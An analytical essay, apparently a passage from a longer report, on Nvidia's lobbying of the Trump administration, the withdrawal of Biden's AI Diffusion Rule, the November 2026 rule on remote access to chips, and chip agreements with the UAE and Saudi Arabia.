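Nvidia's *Public Policy Engagement* (2025) states that the company takes part in policymaking for "the long-term interests of the company and its shareholders". Huang described a broader aim in *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), telling the Senate Banking Committee that the United States does best when the world builds its AI on American technology, and that Americans should get the most advanced chips first and in the largest numbers. He added that the government sets policy and Nvidia's duty is to comply. If Huang sincerely believes that selling more chips abroad makes the country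 safer, he never has to choose between his shareholders and national security. That belief is convenient for him, but it could still be true.

Huang has sometimes made arguments unlikely to please the administration. On a podcast in September 2025, he said he took China's promises to welcome foreign companies at face value, and called the label "China hawk" a badge of shame. Several people in and around the White House complained to Transformer about the remarks. Such remarks would be unlikely in a carefully planned campaign to win over Trump's advisers.

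Later that year Nvidia attacked proposed limits in Congress as the work of "A.I. doomers", people who fear AI could cause a catastrophe, although Republicans had proposed the limits. *Nvidia comes out swinging as Congress weighs limits on China*, a newspaper report, estimated that Nvidia could make up to $50 billion from AI chip sales to China over the following year.

### Pledges of investment and a ballroom

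In early April 2025, when the chip industry expected new limits on the H20, Huang attended a $1 million-a-head dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club. *Trump administration backs off Nvidia's 'H20' chip crackdown after Mar-a-Lago dinner* (Feng and Allyn, 2025) reported that the White House then put the limits on hold, and that Nvidia had promised new investment in American data centres. On April 14 Nvidia announced that it and its partners would build up to $500 billion of AI computing systems in the United States over four years.

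Such a promise gives a president something to announce, but a company gives up little by making it if it would have done the same thing anyway. Demand for AI systems was growing quickly, and Nvidia needed more factories. Nvidia had another reason to please Trump that month, because he was moving to impose tariffs on semiconductors after first exempting them (Goldman, 2025, *Trump's Nvidia deal lays bare the contradictions in America's AI policy*). The pledge therefore cannot be treated as something Nvidia gave in exchange for favorable treatment of the H20.

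Nvidia has also given money to a project close to Trump, the new White House ballroom. In October 2025 Huang told reporters that he was "incredibly proud and delighted" to contribute, according to Quartz. Barber, citing the New York Times, puts the pledge at $25 million. That is five times what Nvidia spent on registered lobbying in all of 2025. No published evidence ties the pledge to a particular licence.

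### The meetings and the decisions that followed

| Date | Contact or pledge | What the government decided |
|---|---|---|
| January 31, 2025 | Huang meets Trump at the White House | No change for about ten weeks |
| Early April 2025 | Mar-a-Lago dinner and promise of investment | H20 limits reportedly put on hold, then a licence requirement on April 9 |
| April 14, 2025 | $500 billion pledge | The H20 requirement stays |
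| Mid-May 2025 | Huang joins Trump in Saudi Arabia | AI Diffusion Rule withdrawn |
| July 2025 | Huang meets Trump in the Oval Office | H20 sales to resume |
| August 2025 | Huang bargains over the government's share | H20 licences, for 15% of revenue |
| Late October 2025 | Huang praises the ballroom project | Trump does not offer Blackwell to China |
| December 3, 2025 | Huang meets Trump, then Republican senators | H200 sales announced on December 8 |
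| May 2026 | Huang joins the Beijing trip | Blackwell stays barred |

*Nvidia CEO Huang meets Trump at White House on Friday* (Lai, Hawkins and Wingrove, 2025) reported the first of these meetings. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang meets behind closed doors with Trump, then Republican senators* (Brown, 2025) reported the December 3 meetings.

A favourable decision soon after a meeting is weak evidence that the meeting caused it. A Republican operative told Transformer that Huang was in the White House "constantly", so almost any decision on chips would have come within a few weeks of a visit. Companies also ask for meetings because they know a decision is coming. The dates do show that Trump had heard Huang's side before deciding, and that Huang had opportunities most companies lack.

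Transformer correctly describes the Mar-a-Lago dinner as preceding Nvidia's victory on China, but the government banned the H20 within days of the dinner and allowed it again only three months later. Feng and Allyn's report that the White House had backed off appeared on April 9, the day the licence requirement took effect. Anyone relying on that report alone would have concluded that the dinner had worked.

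Huang's testimony about the H200 is better evidence of influence, since he described bargaining with Trump over the government's share, which fell to half of Trump's first demand. But Trump was probably already willing to allow the sales when he made that demand, so the testimony explains the terms better than the decision to allow them. It is also incomplete. Huang said "I do not recall" 138 times by the committee chairmen's count, as Bower (2026) noted in *What Jensen Huang Told Congress Behind Closed Doors*, and he could not remember whether he had deleted text messages exchanged with Trump or Lutnick.

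### David Sacks and the officials who already agreed

David Sacks, a technology investor and Trump's AI adviser, was Huang's most important ally inside the White House. Transformer reported that both men believed the United States could beat China in AI only if American companies dominated the world market, and that other officials were reluctant to contradict this view.

Some White House officials may have reached Nvidia's position independently. A New York Times report, excerpted in OODA Loop's *How Nvidia's Jensen Huang Persuaded Trump to Sell A.I. Chips to China*, describes Huang as courting people in the White House who had already "quietly supported global business". An AI industry source close to the administration told Transformer that Huang had not needed to press Trump on the H200, because the people around the president favoured the sale. If that is right, lobbying the White House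 did less to change minds than to help officials who agreed with Nvidia win an internal argument. However, the source was guessing about Trump's reasoning, and thought that advisers had probably misled the president.

Sacks's investments are a possible conflict of interest, but they don't give him an obvious reason to favour chip sales to China. Issue One reported that he had sold high-profile holdings, including Amazon and Meta, but that he and his firm, Craft Ventures, still controlled more than 400 investments in AI-related companies. An American start-up that buys computing power might do better if Nvidia's chips stayed in the US, where a larger supply could lower the price. Sacks also didn't always get his way, since the government banned the H20 more than two months after he took up his post.

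One Republican operative told Transformer of growing tension between Huang and Sacks on one side and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and to some degree Lutnick, on the other. Yet Huang named Lutnick as one of his two main contacts. Outside the government, Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, called Huang "an agent of influence" for the Chinese Communist Party, though Transformer noted that there is no evidence that Huang is a foreign agent.

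### Where companies disagreed

AMD, Nvidia's main American rival in AI chips, wanted much the same policy. China accounted for about a quarter of its revenue in 2024, and the April 2025 ban also stopped sales of its MI308 chip. AMD raised its lobbying spending from $1.1 million in the second quarter of 2025 to $1.5 million in the third, and it accepted the same 15% charge as Nvidia. Its chief executive, Lisa Su, did not have Huang's reputation for access to Trump. AMD still received the same terms, which counts against the idea that the H20 reversal was purely a personal favour to Huang, although it would have been awkward to license one company's chip and refuse its competitor's.

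The large cloud companies were in a different position from Nvidia because they buy its chips and have often had to wait for them. In 2025 Senator Jim Banks proposed the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chip companies serve American buyers before Chinese ones. The Wall Street Journal reported that November that Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business supported the bill. Nvidia campaigned against it. The cloud companies would have benefited from being served first, so their support does not show that they cared more about security than Nvidia did. Like Nvidia, they had good reason to want fewer restrictions on chip sales to their own data centres abroad.

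Anthropic disagreed with Nvidia about the purpose of the controls. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025) that well-enforced controls could keep China from obtaining the millions of chips it would need to match American AI. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it too had a commercial interest in its position. It had worse access to decision-makers than Nvidia. The Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* reported that Anthropic clashed publicly with Sacks and that Amodei then published a post stressing the company's cooperation with the administration. By the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's lobbyists were meeting White House and Commerce Department officials on subjects including export controls, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI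 policy fights* (2026).

### The decisions Nvidia lost

During the Biden years, Nvidia's success in export policy was only loosely related to how much it lobbied. It had no registered lobbyists when BIS restricted its best chips in October 2022, so that defeat is not evidence that lobbying fails. By October 2023 it had spent about $600,000 on lobbying over thirteen months, and BIS banned the A800 and H800 anyway. In 2024 it spent hardly more, yet the H20 stayed on sale and Nvidia's revenue from China rose steeply. Officials' judgement about the H20, or their inability to agree, explains that outcome better than Nvidia's lobbying budget, which was smaller than those of many trade groups.

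Nvidia's access to decision-makers did not prevent the April 2025 ban, which the company said would cost it $5.5 billion. By then Huang had met the president and attended the dinner, Nvidia had raised its lobbying spending and promised investment, and Sacks was in the White House. This access delayed the ban by a few days at most.

Huang's campaign is one plausible reason the government reversed its position on H20 sales between April and July. But the United States was also negotiating with China over rare earth magnets in those months, and Lutnick told CNBC that the renewed chip sales were linked to the magnet agreement. Huang may have persuaded Trump that the H20 was harmless, or Trump may have needed a concession for Beijing and used Huang's arguments as a respectable justification, and the timing doesn't favor either explanation.

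The decision on Blackwell is the clearest sign that Nvidia's influence had limits. Trump considered allowing a version of the chip into China before he met President Xi in October 2025. According to the Wall Street Journal, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and other senior advisers, including Lutnick, talked him out of it. Huang had more at stake with Blackwell than with any older chip and had the same access to the president, but this time several cabinet members objected together. Five weeks later Trump approved the H200, which still far exceeded the 2023 limits but gave Blackwell's opponents less to object to.

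Trump has since sounded less firm. On December 1, 2026, he played down the Blackwell restrictions and defended Huang (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump plays down Blackwell export curbs as he backs Jensen Huang*). By then, congressional leaders had agreed to include a ban of at least 18 months on such sales in the annual defence bill, which would take the decision away from the president. The Senate Banking Committee has also asked Lutnick to testify on December 17 and authorised a subpoena in case he does not appear.

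## The AI Diffusion Rule and its withdrawal

Under the limits of 2022 and 2023, Chinese companies could still get restricted computing power by obtaining chips through a buyer in a third country or by renting chips in a data centre abroad, which is known as remote access. On January 13, 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country. The Trump administration announced the rule's withdrawal in May, two days before companies had to comply. It did not legally repeal the rule until November 2026, when it issued a narrower one against some of the same risks.

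### Three tiers of countries

AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a copy of the regulations in an archive of AI laws, names 18 allies, including Britain, France, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Companies with headquarters in the United States or one of these countries could buy advanced chips without a licence for use in any of them. The buyer had to certify that it would not pass the chips to anyone outside the group, or rent them to an outsider for training the most advanced closed models. Sellers had to send BIS the certificates of the largest buyers, those receiving the equivalent of about 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

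The lowest tier consisted of Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo. *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, by the law firm Perkins Coie, lists 22 of these, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. BIS kept its presumption of denial for all of them.

Every other country fell into the middle tier, including India, Brazil, Singapore, Israel, Switzerland, the Gulf states and 17 of the 27 members of the European Union. The restrictions depended on where a company was headquartered as well as where its data centre was located. A Chinese company building in France would still have faced a presumption of denial, and an Indian company building there would still have needed a licence.

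### The cap per country and the ways around it

For a country in the middle tier, BIS would presume approval until the chips it had licensed since the start of 2025 reached a total of 790 million TPP. It would then refuse further applications until the end of 2027. The H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the cap works out as:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 50,000 H100s

The same allowance would have covered 50,000 of the newer H200s. The H20 fell below the performance limits, so it would not have counted against the allowance.

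A government could have its country's cap doubled by giving assurances to the United States. The cap also left out small orders and any chips that went to companies with a BIS authorisation for their data centres. These allowances were large:

| Allowance | TPP (millions) | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 | 1,700 |
| Country cap, 2025 to 2027 | 790 | 50,000 |
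| Country cap with government assurances | 1,580 | 100,000 |
| National authorisation, per company per country, early 2025 | 633 | 40,000 |
| National authorisation, end of 2025 | 1,582.5 | 100,000 |
| National authorisation, 2027 | 5,064 | 320,000 |

The exception for small orders let universities and ordinary businesses buy chips without a licence. BIS counted a parent company and its subsidiaries as one buyer, but 30 unrelated buyers could together have imported as much in one year as the country cap allowed in three. A smuggler with enough shell companies could have used the exception to get around the cap. BIS would have had a record of the buyers, though, because sellers had to send it each buyer's certificate and notify it before making shipments equivalent to about 200 H100s.

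Companies from anywhere outside the lowest tier could apply for a national authorisation, which covered their data centres in one country. Its allowance rose every quarter to a final figure of 320,000 GPUs, according to the law firm Clifford Chance in *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). A single authorised company could therefore have held more than six times as many chips in a country as the country cap allowed everyone else.

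American and allied companies could instead apply for a universal authorisation, which covered data centres in every country outside the lowest tier. They had to keep at least 75% of their AI computing power in the United States and the 18 allied countries, and could put no more than 7% in any one country outside that group. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States. For example, an American cloud company with the equivalent of a million H100s could have put 70,000 of them in Malaysia without any counting towards Malaysia's cap of 50,000.

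The cap therefore mattered most to large buyers without an authorisation, and gave them a strong reason to apply for one and accept its security conditions. National authorisations also required an arrangement between the two governments, which would have given Washington bargaining power with most countries, whether or not officials intended this.

### Security conditions for data centres

Authorised data centres had to meet FedRAMP High, the strictest standard the US government applies to cloud services that handle its unclassified data, and an outside assessor had to certify their compliance every year. The rule prohibited windows in the server rooms. It required either guards on patrol around the clock or an alarm system with a 15-minute response time. Operators had to vet their staff and exclude people who had worked for the Chinese government, military or intelligence services. They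 also had to report their chips to BIS twice a year.

Applicants for a national authorisation had to show how they would verify that chips had not left the country. The rule suggested measuring how long a chip takes to exchange a signal with a nearby secure server. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a quick enough reply proves that the chip is close by.

Operators also had to stop depending on advanced chips and networking equipment from Chinese companies. There is a security reason for this, because such equipment could contain backdoors. But the condition would also have kept Huawei out of many of the world's largest data centres and left that business to American and allied suppliers.

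### The first controls on model weights

The rule also restricted exports of a model's parameters, known as model weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the chips, data or expertise that went into training it, so a country that controls only chip exports can still lose control of the models trained on those chips.

BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) set the initial threshold for controls on closed model weights at 10^26 computational operations in training. Exporting weights above that threshold required a licence, with a presumption of denial for recipients from outside the United States and the 18 allied countries. American and allied companies could store such weights in secure data centres abroad without a licence, except in the lowest tier. The controls also covered weights produced abroad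 with advanced American chips.

The country cap of 50,000 H100s was large enough to train a model using 10^26 operations. Running at 40% of their top 16-bit speed, a common level in large training runs, the chips would perform about 2 × 10^19 operations per second and finish in roughly 58 days, but one developer would have needed the country's whole allowance for that time.

DeepSeek's training run used 2.8 million hours on Nvidia H800s. Even at the chip's top 8-bit speed, that is about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. A Chinese company could therefore have rented chips abroad to train a similar model without coming under the new controls on weights. The rule also let authorised data centres rent out chips for inference, unless the United States later restricted this in its own data centres.

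BIS exempted open-weight models, which anyone can download, and closed models less capable than the best open one, even if they were above the threshold. An American developer could have published a model's weights worldwide, including in China, but would have needed a licence to send them privately to a bank in India. The exemption for weaker closed models makes sense, since nobody gains much from stealing a model when a better one is free. However, it let developers determine how far the controls reached, because the release of one powerful open model could exempt every weaker closed model.

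To prevent theft, authorised data centres had to keep controlled weights on devices that no other organisation used and limit how fast data could leave through any connection to those devices. Any connection fast enough to copy out the weights within six months had to be a narrow interface that the operator had checked against such theft. For a one-terabyte model, this applied to any connection faster than about 63 kilobytes per second.

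BIS gave broader reasons for these controls than it had in 2022. FR Tracker's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) reproduces the opening of the rule's official explanation, which cites intelligence and homeland security assessments that AI could help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction. That danger doesn't depend on China's military, and it helps explain why BIS wanted controls covering nearly every country.

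### The objections and the officials' case

Nvidia complained that officials had drafted the rule in secret and said it would weaken American companies against foreign competitors. Oracle, which rents out computing power in many countries, warned that it would shift business to Chinese companies. Microsoft objected mainly to the caps. It was willing to accept security conditions, but argued that countries in the middle tier would turn to China if they could not count on American supply. The European Commission objected to the unequal treatment of EU members, and Poland and Switzerland were among the governments unhappy with their place in the middle tier.

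In *The Parting Blow*, the law firm ArentFox Schiff criticised the uniform cap, noting that India would get the same allowance as the Solomon Islands. The firm expected a "compliance nightmare" for everyone, including BIS.

The officials behind the rule had anticipated some of these complaints. In the January announcement, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the rule would keep the infrastructure for training the most advanced AI in the United States and closely allied countries, help American AI spread around the world, and counter serious circumvention of the existing controls. BIS said the exceptions would let harmless sales proceed. In *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, it added that setting allowances three years ahead would give companies predictability.

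Nvidia's complaint about secrecy had some merit, because BIS issued the rule with immediate legal effect and invited public comments only afterwards. But BIS gave companies four months before they had to comply, partly so that they could comment, and it had received 67 comments by the end of that period (BIS, 2025). The law firm Gibson Dunn, in *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), described the rule as the product of a broad process across the government.

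Large Indian companies could have applied for separate allowances of up to 320,000 H100s each, which weakens the complaint about India. But smaller companies might not have been able to afford FedRAMP High security, in which case they would have had to share the cap of 50,000 and compete with American cloud companies whose chips did not count towards it.

The warning about China depended on whether Chinese companies could supply the chips. In early 2025 they were short of high-bandwidth memory and could not easily meet demand at home, let alone replace Nvidia in a hundred countries. The argument was stronger for later years, because a government planning data centres for 2030 would have had reason to worry about relying on the United States after it had imposed a cap.

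All three companies stood to lose sales under the rule. Nvidia's interest was the most straightforward, because it could sell to almost any buyer the caps would have excluded. Microsoft would probably have qualified for a universal authorisation and gained an advantage over local competitors, which makes its objection to the caps a little more persuasive. But it would still have had to stay within the 7% limit, and it would have lost customers if whole countries had turned away from American suppliers.

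### The withdrawal and the guidance of May 2025

BIS announced in mid-May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule. The law firm Akin Gump reports in *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told enforcement officials not to enforce it. BIS said the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies with new requirements, and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. The announcement came in the same week as large chip agreements with Gulf states, which the rule had placed in the second tier.

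Both reasons concern the rule's drawbacks. The Export Control Reform Act directs officials to consider economic costs, and a control that alienates partners can harm security, so both were legitimate reasons to change the rule. But neither implies that the risk of diversion, remote access or model theft had fallen. Kessler still promised to keep the technology from adversaries while sharing it with trusted countries. Jenner & Block, another law firm, wrote in *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* that the concerns behind the rule "remain as salient as ever". It added that the administration might use new restrictions as leverage in trade negotiations.

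BIS issued three guidance documents with the announcement, which the research firm Kharon described as taking narrower aim at China:

- The guidance on diversion listed warning signs that a buyer might be passing chips on to China, and checks that sellers should make.
- A policy statement warned that a licence might be necessary if a supplier knew that its chips would train AI models for a Chinese company and that the models would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.
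- The guidance on Chinese chips warned companies that using Huawei's most advanced AI chips could violate American law, because manufacturers had probably made them in breach of US export controls.

The documents mostly explained how BIS interpreted existing rules. A Chinese company could still rent a large number of advanced chips in Malaysia for ordinary commercial work if the supplier had no knowledge of a prohibited use. The warning about Huawei's chips also helped Nvidia by making its main Chinese competitor riskier to buy from.

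### Eighteen months without a formal repeal

According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, BIS had promised to publish the repeal in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and to issue a replacement. It did neither for the next year and a half. The rule stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations, so a company that ignored its licence requirements was relying on the government's promise not to enforce them.

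BIS came close to issuing a replacement early in 2026. Chemical Facility Security News, a blog that follows federal rulemaking, reported in *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026) that a final rule had gone to the White House for review on February 26. BIS withdrew it on March 13, according to the blog's *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). In its published agenda, the government had described the plan as repealing "portions" of the Biden rule and replacing them with a more streamlined framework.

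At the request of Senator Elizabeth Warren, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) examined whether the withdrawal had followed the law. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision of May 12, found that the AI Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect. The 2025 press release had two versions. In one, BIS had "announced" the repeal, and in the other it had only "initiated" it. The Commerce Department told GAO that the repeal was only beginning and that its policy of non-enforcement was an internal matter. GAO disagreed that the policy was internal, partly because Commerce had told GAO it would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace". GAO concluded that the announcement was a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress before it took effect.

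BIS finally published the repeal on November 19, 2026, as part of a new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). BIS confirmed in it that it had never enforced the 2025 rule, but kept two of that rule's provisions: an exception for companies that manufacture chips and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing.

### The November 2026 rule

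The new rule makes two main changes, one aimed at remote access and the other at diversion. The first requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if the supplier knows it will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power (about 760 H100s) to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the limit applies to each data centre, or to each group of data centres that work together as one. The rule also covers chips already abroad if their owner later starts renting them to Chinese customers above the limit. Data centres that were already renting out chips above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence.

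With 760 H100s, a Chinese developer could repeat DeepSeek's training run in about five months. Reaching 10^26 operations would take more than ten years at the 40% rate used above. A developer could rent just under the limit at each of several unconnected data centres, but that would help with inference much more than with training one large model. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what an online shop or social network shows its users.

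The rule also requires a licence to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal. American companies operating there are exempt if their suppliers file reports. The first monthly reporting period began on December 1, according to the investment writer Michael Gayed in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026). The exemption does not cover remote access, so an American cloud company in Malaysia still needs a licence to import chips that it will rent to Chinese customers above the limit.

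| | January 2025 rule | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Where advanced chips need a licence | Worldwide, with an exemption for 18 allies | Countries covered before 2025, plus five more |
| Cap per country | About 50,000 H100s, with large exceptions | None |
| Chinese companies renting chips abroad | Restricted mainly for training the most advanced closed models | Licence required above about 760 H100s per data centre |
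| American companies' data centres abroad | No more than 7% of computing power in one middle-tier country | No licence for the five added countries if suppliers report |
| Model weights | Licence required for the most advanced closed models | No control |

Gayed, who favours deregulation, welcomed the new rule as an advantage for American companies over foreign competitors in the five countries. The 2025 rule had also favoured American cloud companies, but it required strict security in return. BIS can defend the newer exemption by arguing that American companies are easier to investigate and punish. However, the exemption also saves these companies money, and having an American headquarters does not prevent a company's local employees or customers from diverting chips.

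BIS also threatened countries that tolerate evasion of the security controls with penalties, including import restrictions. The US government could also use this threat in trade negotiations, although BIS presented the measures only as a way to stop evasion.

BIS (2026) said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, not BIS, wrote the rule and directed its release. Stan (2026) reported in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told The Next Web they had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". BIS's statement suggests that other parts of the government had lost patience with the Commerce Department, or that Commerce wanted to distance itself from the rule. It also fits the reported tension between Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jensen Huang's allies.

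Political pressure probably affected the timing. In *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, Dille (2026) called the rule the first policy response to the scandal involving Huang. Morrison Foerster noted that observers also expected intense scrutiny from Congress.

### The security problem after the withdrawal

The administration's own rule is the best evidence that diversion and remote access were still problems after May 2025. All five countries that BIS singled out in 2026 had been in the middle tier of the 2025 rule. For the 18 months in between, a company could ship H100s to a local buyer in any of them without a licence, as long as it did not know that the chips were intended for a prohibited destination or use.

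The administration could reasonably argue that it was right to reject worldwide licensing, because the 2026 rule restricts Chinese remote access more tightly than Biden's 2025 rule did and does not cap sales to Poland or India. But that is an argument for replacing the 2025 rule, and the administration stopped enforcing that rule with nothing comparable in its place. BIS's small staff and disagreements within the government may explain much of the delay. Still, officials who considered remote access urgent could have kept the 2025 rule's provisions on it or issued a narrow control in 2025.

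The two administrations disagreed about where the largest data centres should be. Sullivan wanted the infrastructure for training the most advanced models to stay in the United States and allied countries. The 2026 rule does not limit how much computing power a company from a friendly country can build abroad, so the Trump administration either did not share that concern or thought that American sales were worth the risk.

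The removal of protections against the theft of model weights is harder to explain as a difference over policy. The 2026 rule removed the controls on weights and the security conditions for authorised data centres without equivalent replacements. The controls had flaws, particularly the exemption that depended on open models, but stolen weights were no less useful to a thief in 2026 than in January 2025.

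## Chip sales to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia

President Trump toured the Gulf in the week that BIS announced the withdrawal of the AI Diffusion Rule. During the trip, his administration reached a preliminary agreement to let the United Arab Emirates (UAE) import up to 500,000 advanced chips a year, and American companies announced large sales to Saudi Arabia. In return for the chips, the Gulf governments offered investment in the United States and a break with Chinese suppliers. Six months later, the Commerce Department authorised the first sales to the Gulf's own companies under these agreements, for far fewer chips. In July 2026, BIS let G42, the UAE's leading AI company, buy chips without a licence. By then, an investment vehicle linked to G42's chairman had bought almost half of the Trump family's cryptocurrency business.

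### G42, Huawei and Microsoft

In October 2023, BIS extended its licence requirement for advanced chips beyond China to countries through which China might obtain them. It applied the requirement to countries on existing lists, including a list of countries of concern for missile technology that contained the UAE and Saudi Arabia. BIS described how this worked for the UAE in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). The requirement was separate from the AI Diffusion Rule. The withdrawal of that rule in May 2025 removed the cap on chips per country, but Gulf companies still needed American permission to buy chips.

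G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president. *American National Security for Sale*, a partisan staff report from Senate Banking Democrats that relies mostly on press investigations, says the company had built its infrastructure with Huawei and other Chinese companies. It also cites a Financial Times report that American intelligence had found that G42 was providing technology that China used to improve its missiles.

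G42 removed its Huawei equipment and sold its stakes in Chinese technology companies, and in April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it for a minority stake and a board seat. *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez 2025), a study for CSET, describes G42's break with China as voluntary, though the company acted partly in anticipation of the Microsoft deal. The break may have been incomplete. Senate Democrats cite a Bloomberg report that Lunate, an Abu Dhabi investment firm, took over G42's China fund, which would have kept those holdings in Abu Dhabi.

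Microsoft and G42 also signed an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. Despite its name, this is a contract between the two companies, negotiated with advice from the US and UAE governments. It commits both companies to follow American export law and prevent diversion. Microsoft has said G42 would screen out Chinese customers. If G42 breaks the agreement, Microsoft can seek financial penalties through arbitration in London.

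In September 2024 the Biden administration approved the export of advanced chips to a Microsoft-operated facility in the UAE. Microsoft runs its own cloud inside G42's data centre there, so an American company controls who uses the chips. G42 also promised to run its applications on Microsoft's cloud, so Microsoft benefited commercially. Even so, a security motive explains the 2024 bargain well, because G42 badly wanted the chips and Washington approved the export only after G42 had given up Huawei and accepted an American operator.

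### The May 2025 agreements

The May 2025 agreements were much larger. According to Chavez, G42 could expect about 100,000 of the UAE's 500,000 chips a year under the preliminary agreement, and American companies such as Microsoft and Oracle would use the other 400,000 in their own operations there. The chips were to come from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB300.

G42 would also build a 10-square-mile campus in Abu Dhabi with a capacity of 5 gigawatts, about the output of five large nuclear reactors. The first part, Stargate UAE, is a 1-gigawatt cluster that G42 is developing with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. The Middle East Institute, a think tank in Washington, estimates that one gigawatt can power roughly 500,000 chips. By that estimate, the finished campus could power about 2.5 million chips, or five years of imports at the agreed rate. The negotiators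 may have based the yearly number on the size of the campus.

The Saudi agreements were smaller and mostly between companies. Humain, an AI company owned by the Saudi sovereign wealth fund and chaired by Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, ordered 18,000 GB300 chips from Nvidia and spoke of hundreds of thousands over five years. Amazon's cloud business and Humain announced that they would jointly invest more than $5 billion in a separate group of data centres that Amazon would operate. Chavez found no agreement between the American and Saudi governments comparable to the one with the UAE.

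In return, the UAE promised to invest in, build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. It had already pledged in March 2025 to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years, or $140 billion a year. That is about a quarter of the UAE's annual economic output, so it is hard to believe all of it will be new money. Saudi Arabia pledged $600 billion.

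The promise of matching data centres has a plausible security purpose, since it would stop the Gulf sites from reducing America's share of the world's computing power. The general investment pledges have no such purpose, because Emirati money in American factories or real estate would not reduce any risk that G42 passes chips to China.

Nvidia also stood to gain. In a June letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), five Democratic senators valued 35,000 of the chips at more than $1 billion, or roughly $29,000 each. At that price, 500,000 chips a year would bring in over $14 billion, more than half of what Nvidia earned from Chinese customers in its best year. The government had stopped H20 sales to China only a month before, and sales to the Gulf could replace much of that revenue.

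### How the UAE's chips compare with the old cap

The AI Diffusion Rule measured its caps in TPP. Each GPU in a GB300 system can perform 15,000 trillion operations per second at 4 bits, which gives a TPP of 60,000, or 3.8 times that of an H100. The country cap therefore works out as:

790,000,000 ÷ 60,000 = about 13,200 GB300s over three years

| Allowance or agreement | Number of GB300s |
|---|---|
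| Old rule: country cap, 2025 to 2027 | 13,200 |
| Old rule: one company with a national authorisation, end of 2025 | 26,400 |
| Old rule: one company with a national authorisation, 2027 | 84,400 |
| Authorised for G42 in November 2025 | 35,000 |
| G42's expected share, each year | 100,000 |
| Whole UAE, each year | 500,000 |

The UAE's yearly allowance was 38 times what the country cap would have permitted in three years, but this comparison overstates how strict the old rule was, because the cap excluded authorised data centres. With a national authorisation, G42 could have had 26,400 GB300s by the end of 2025 and three times as many in 2027. The Trump administration authorised 35,000 in November 2025, only a third more than the 2025 figure. Under the old rule, G42 would have had to meet published security standards first, and the US government might have refused it an authorisation because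 of its history with China.

The full agreement went well beyond what the old rule allowed. G42 alone would have passed the 2027 limit within the first year. The American companies would have had trouble staying within their own 7% limit, because putting 400,000 GB300s in the UAE would have required them to have the equivalent of almost 22 million H100s worldwide.

### Six months of delay

Chavez reported in October 2025 that the two governments were still negotiating security conditions, and that no licence for Humain's first 18,000 chips had become public. The same month, Bloomberg reported that BIS had issued the first licences under the UAE agreement, after the Emiratis drew up plans to invest an equal amount in the United States. The licences covered sales to American companies operating in the UAE and excluded G42. Microsoft later confirmed that it had received licences in September.

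The order of these approvals is consistent with both national-security and commercial motives. Officials approved American operators before G42, as they would if they were worried about diversion. If Bloomberg's account is right, they also waited for investment plans, which suggests that they were using the licences to get the UAE to keep its promises.

On November 19, 2025, the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain to buy up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each. Trump had appeared with the Saudi crown prince, Jensen Huang and Elon Musk at an investment forum hours earlier, according to Hancock (2026), in *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE*. Humain had announced the same day that it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, so the authorisation covered about 6% of that number.

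The timing suggests the administration wanted something to announce during the visit, though a security review could also have finished by then. The Middle East Institute called the number modest, since 35,000 chips would use only about 7% of a gigawatt. It thought the legal precedent was more important, and that judgement held up well for the UAE.

### Sales without a licence

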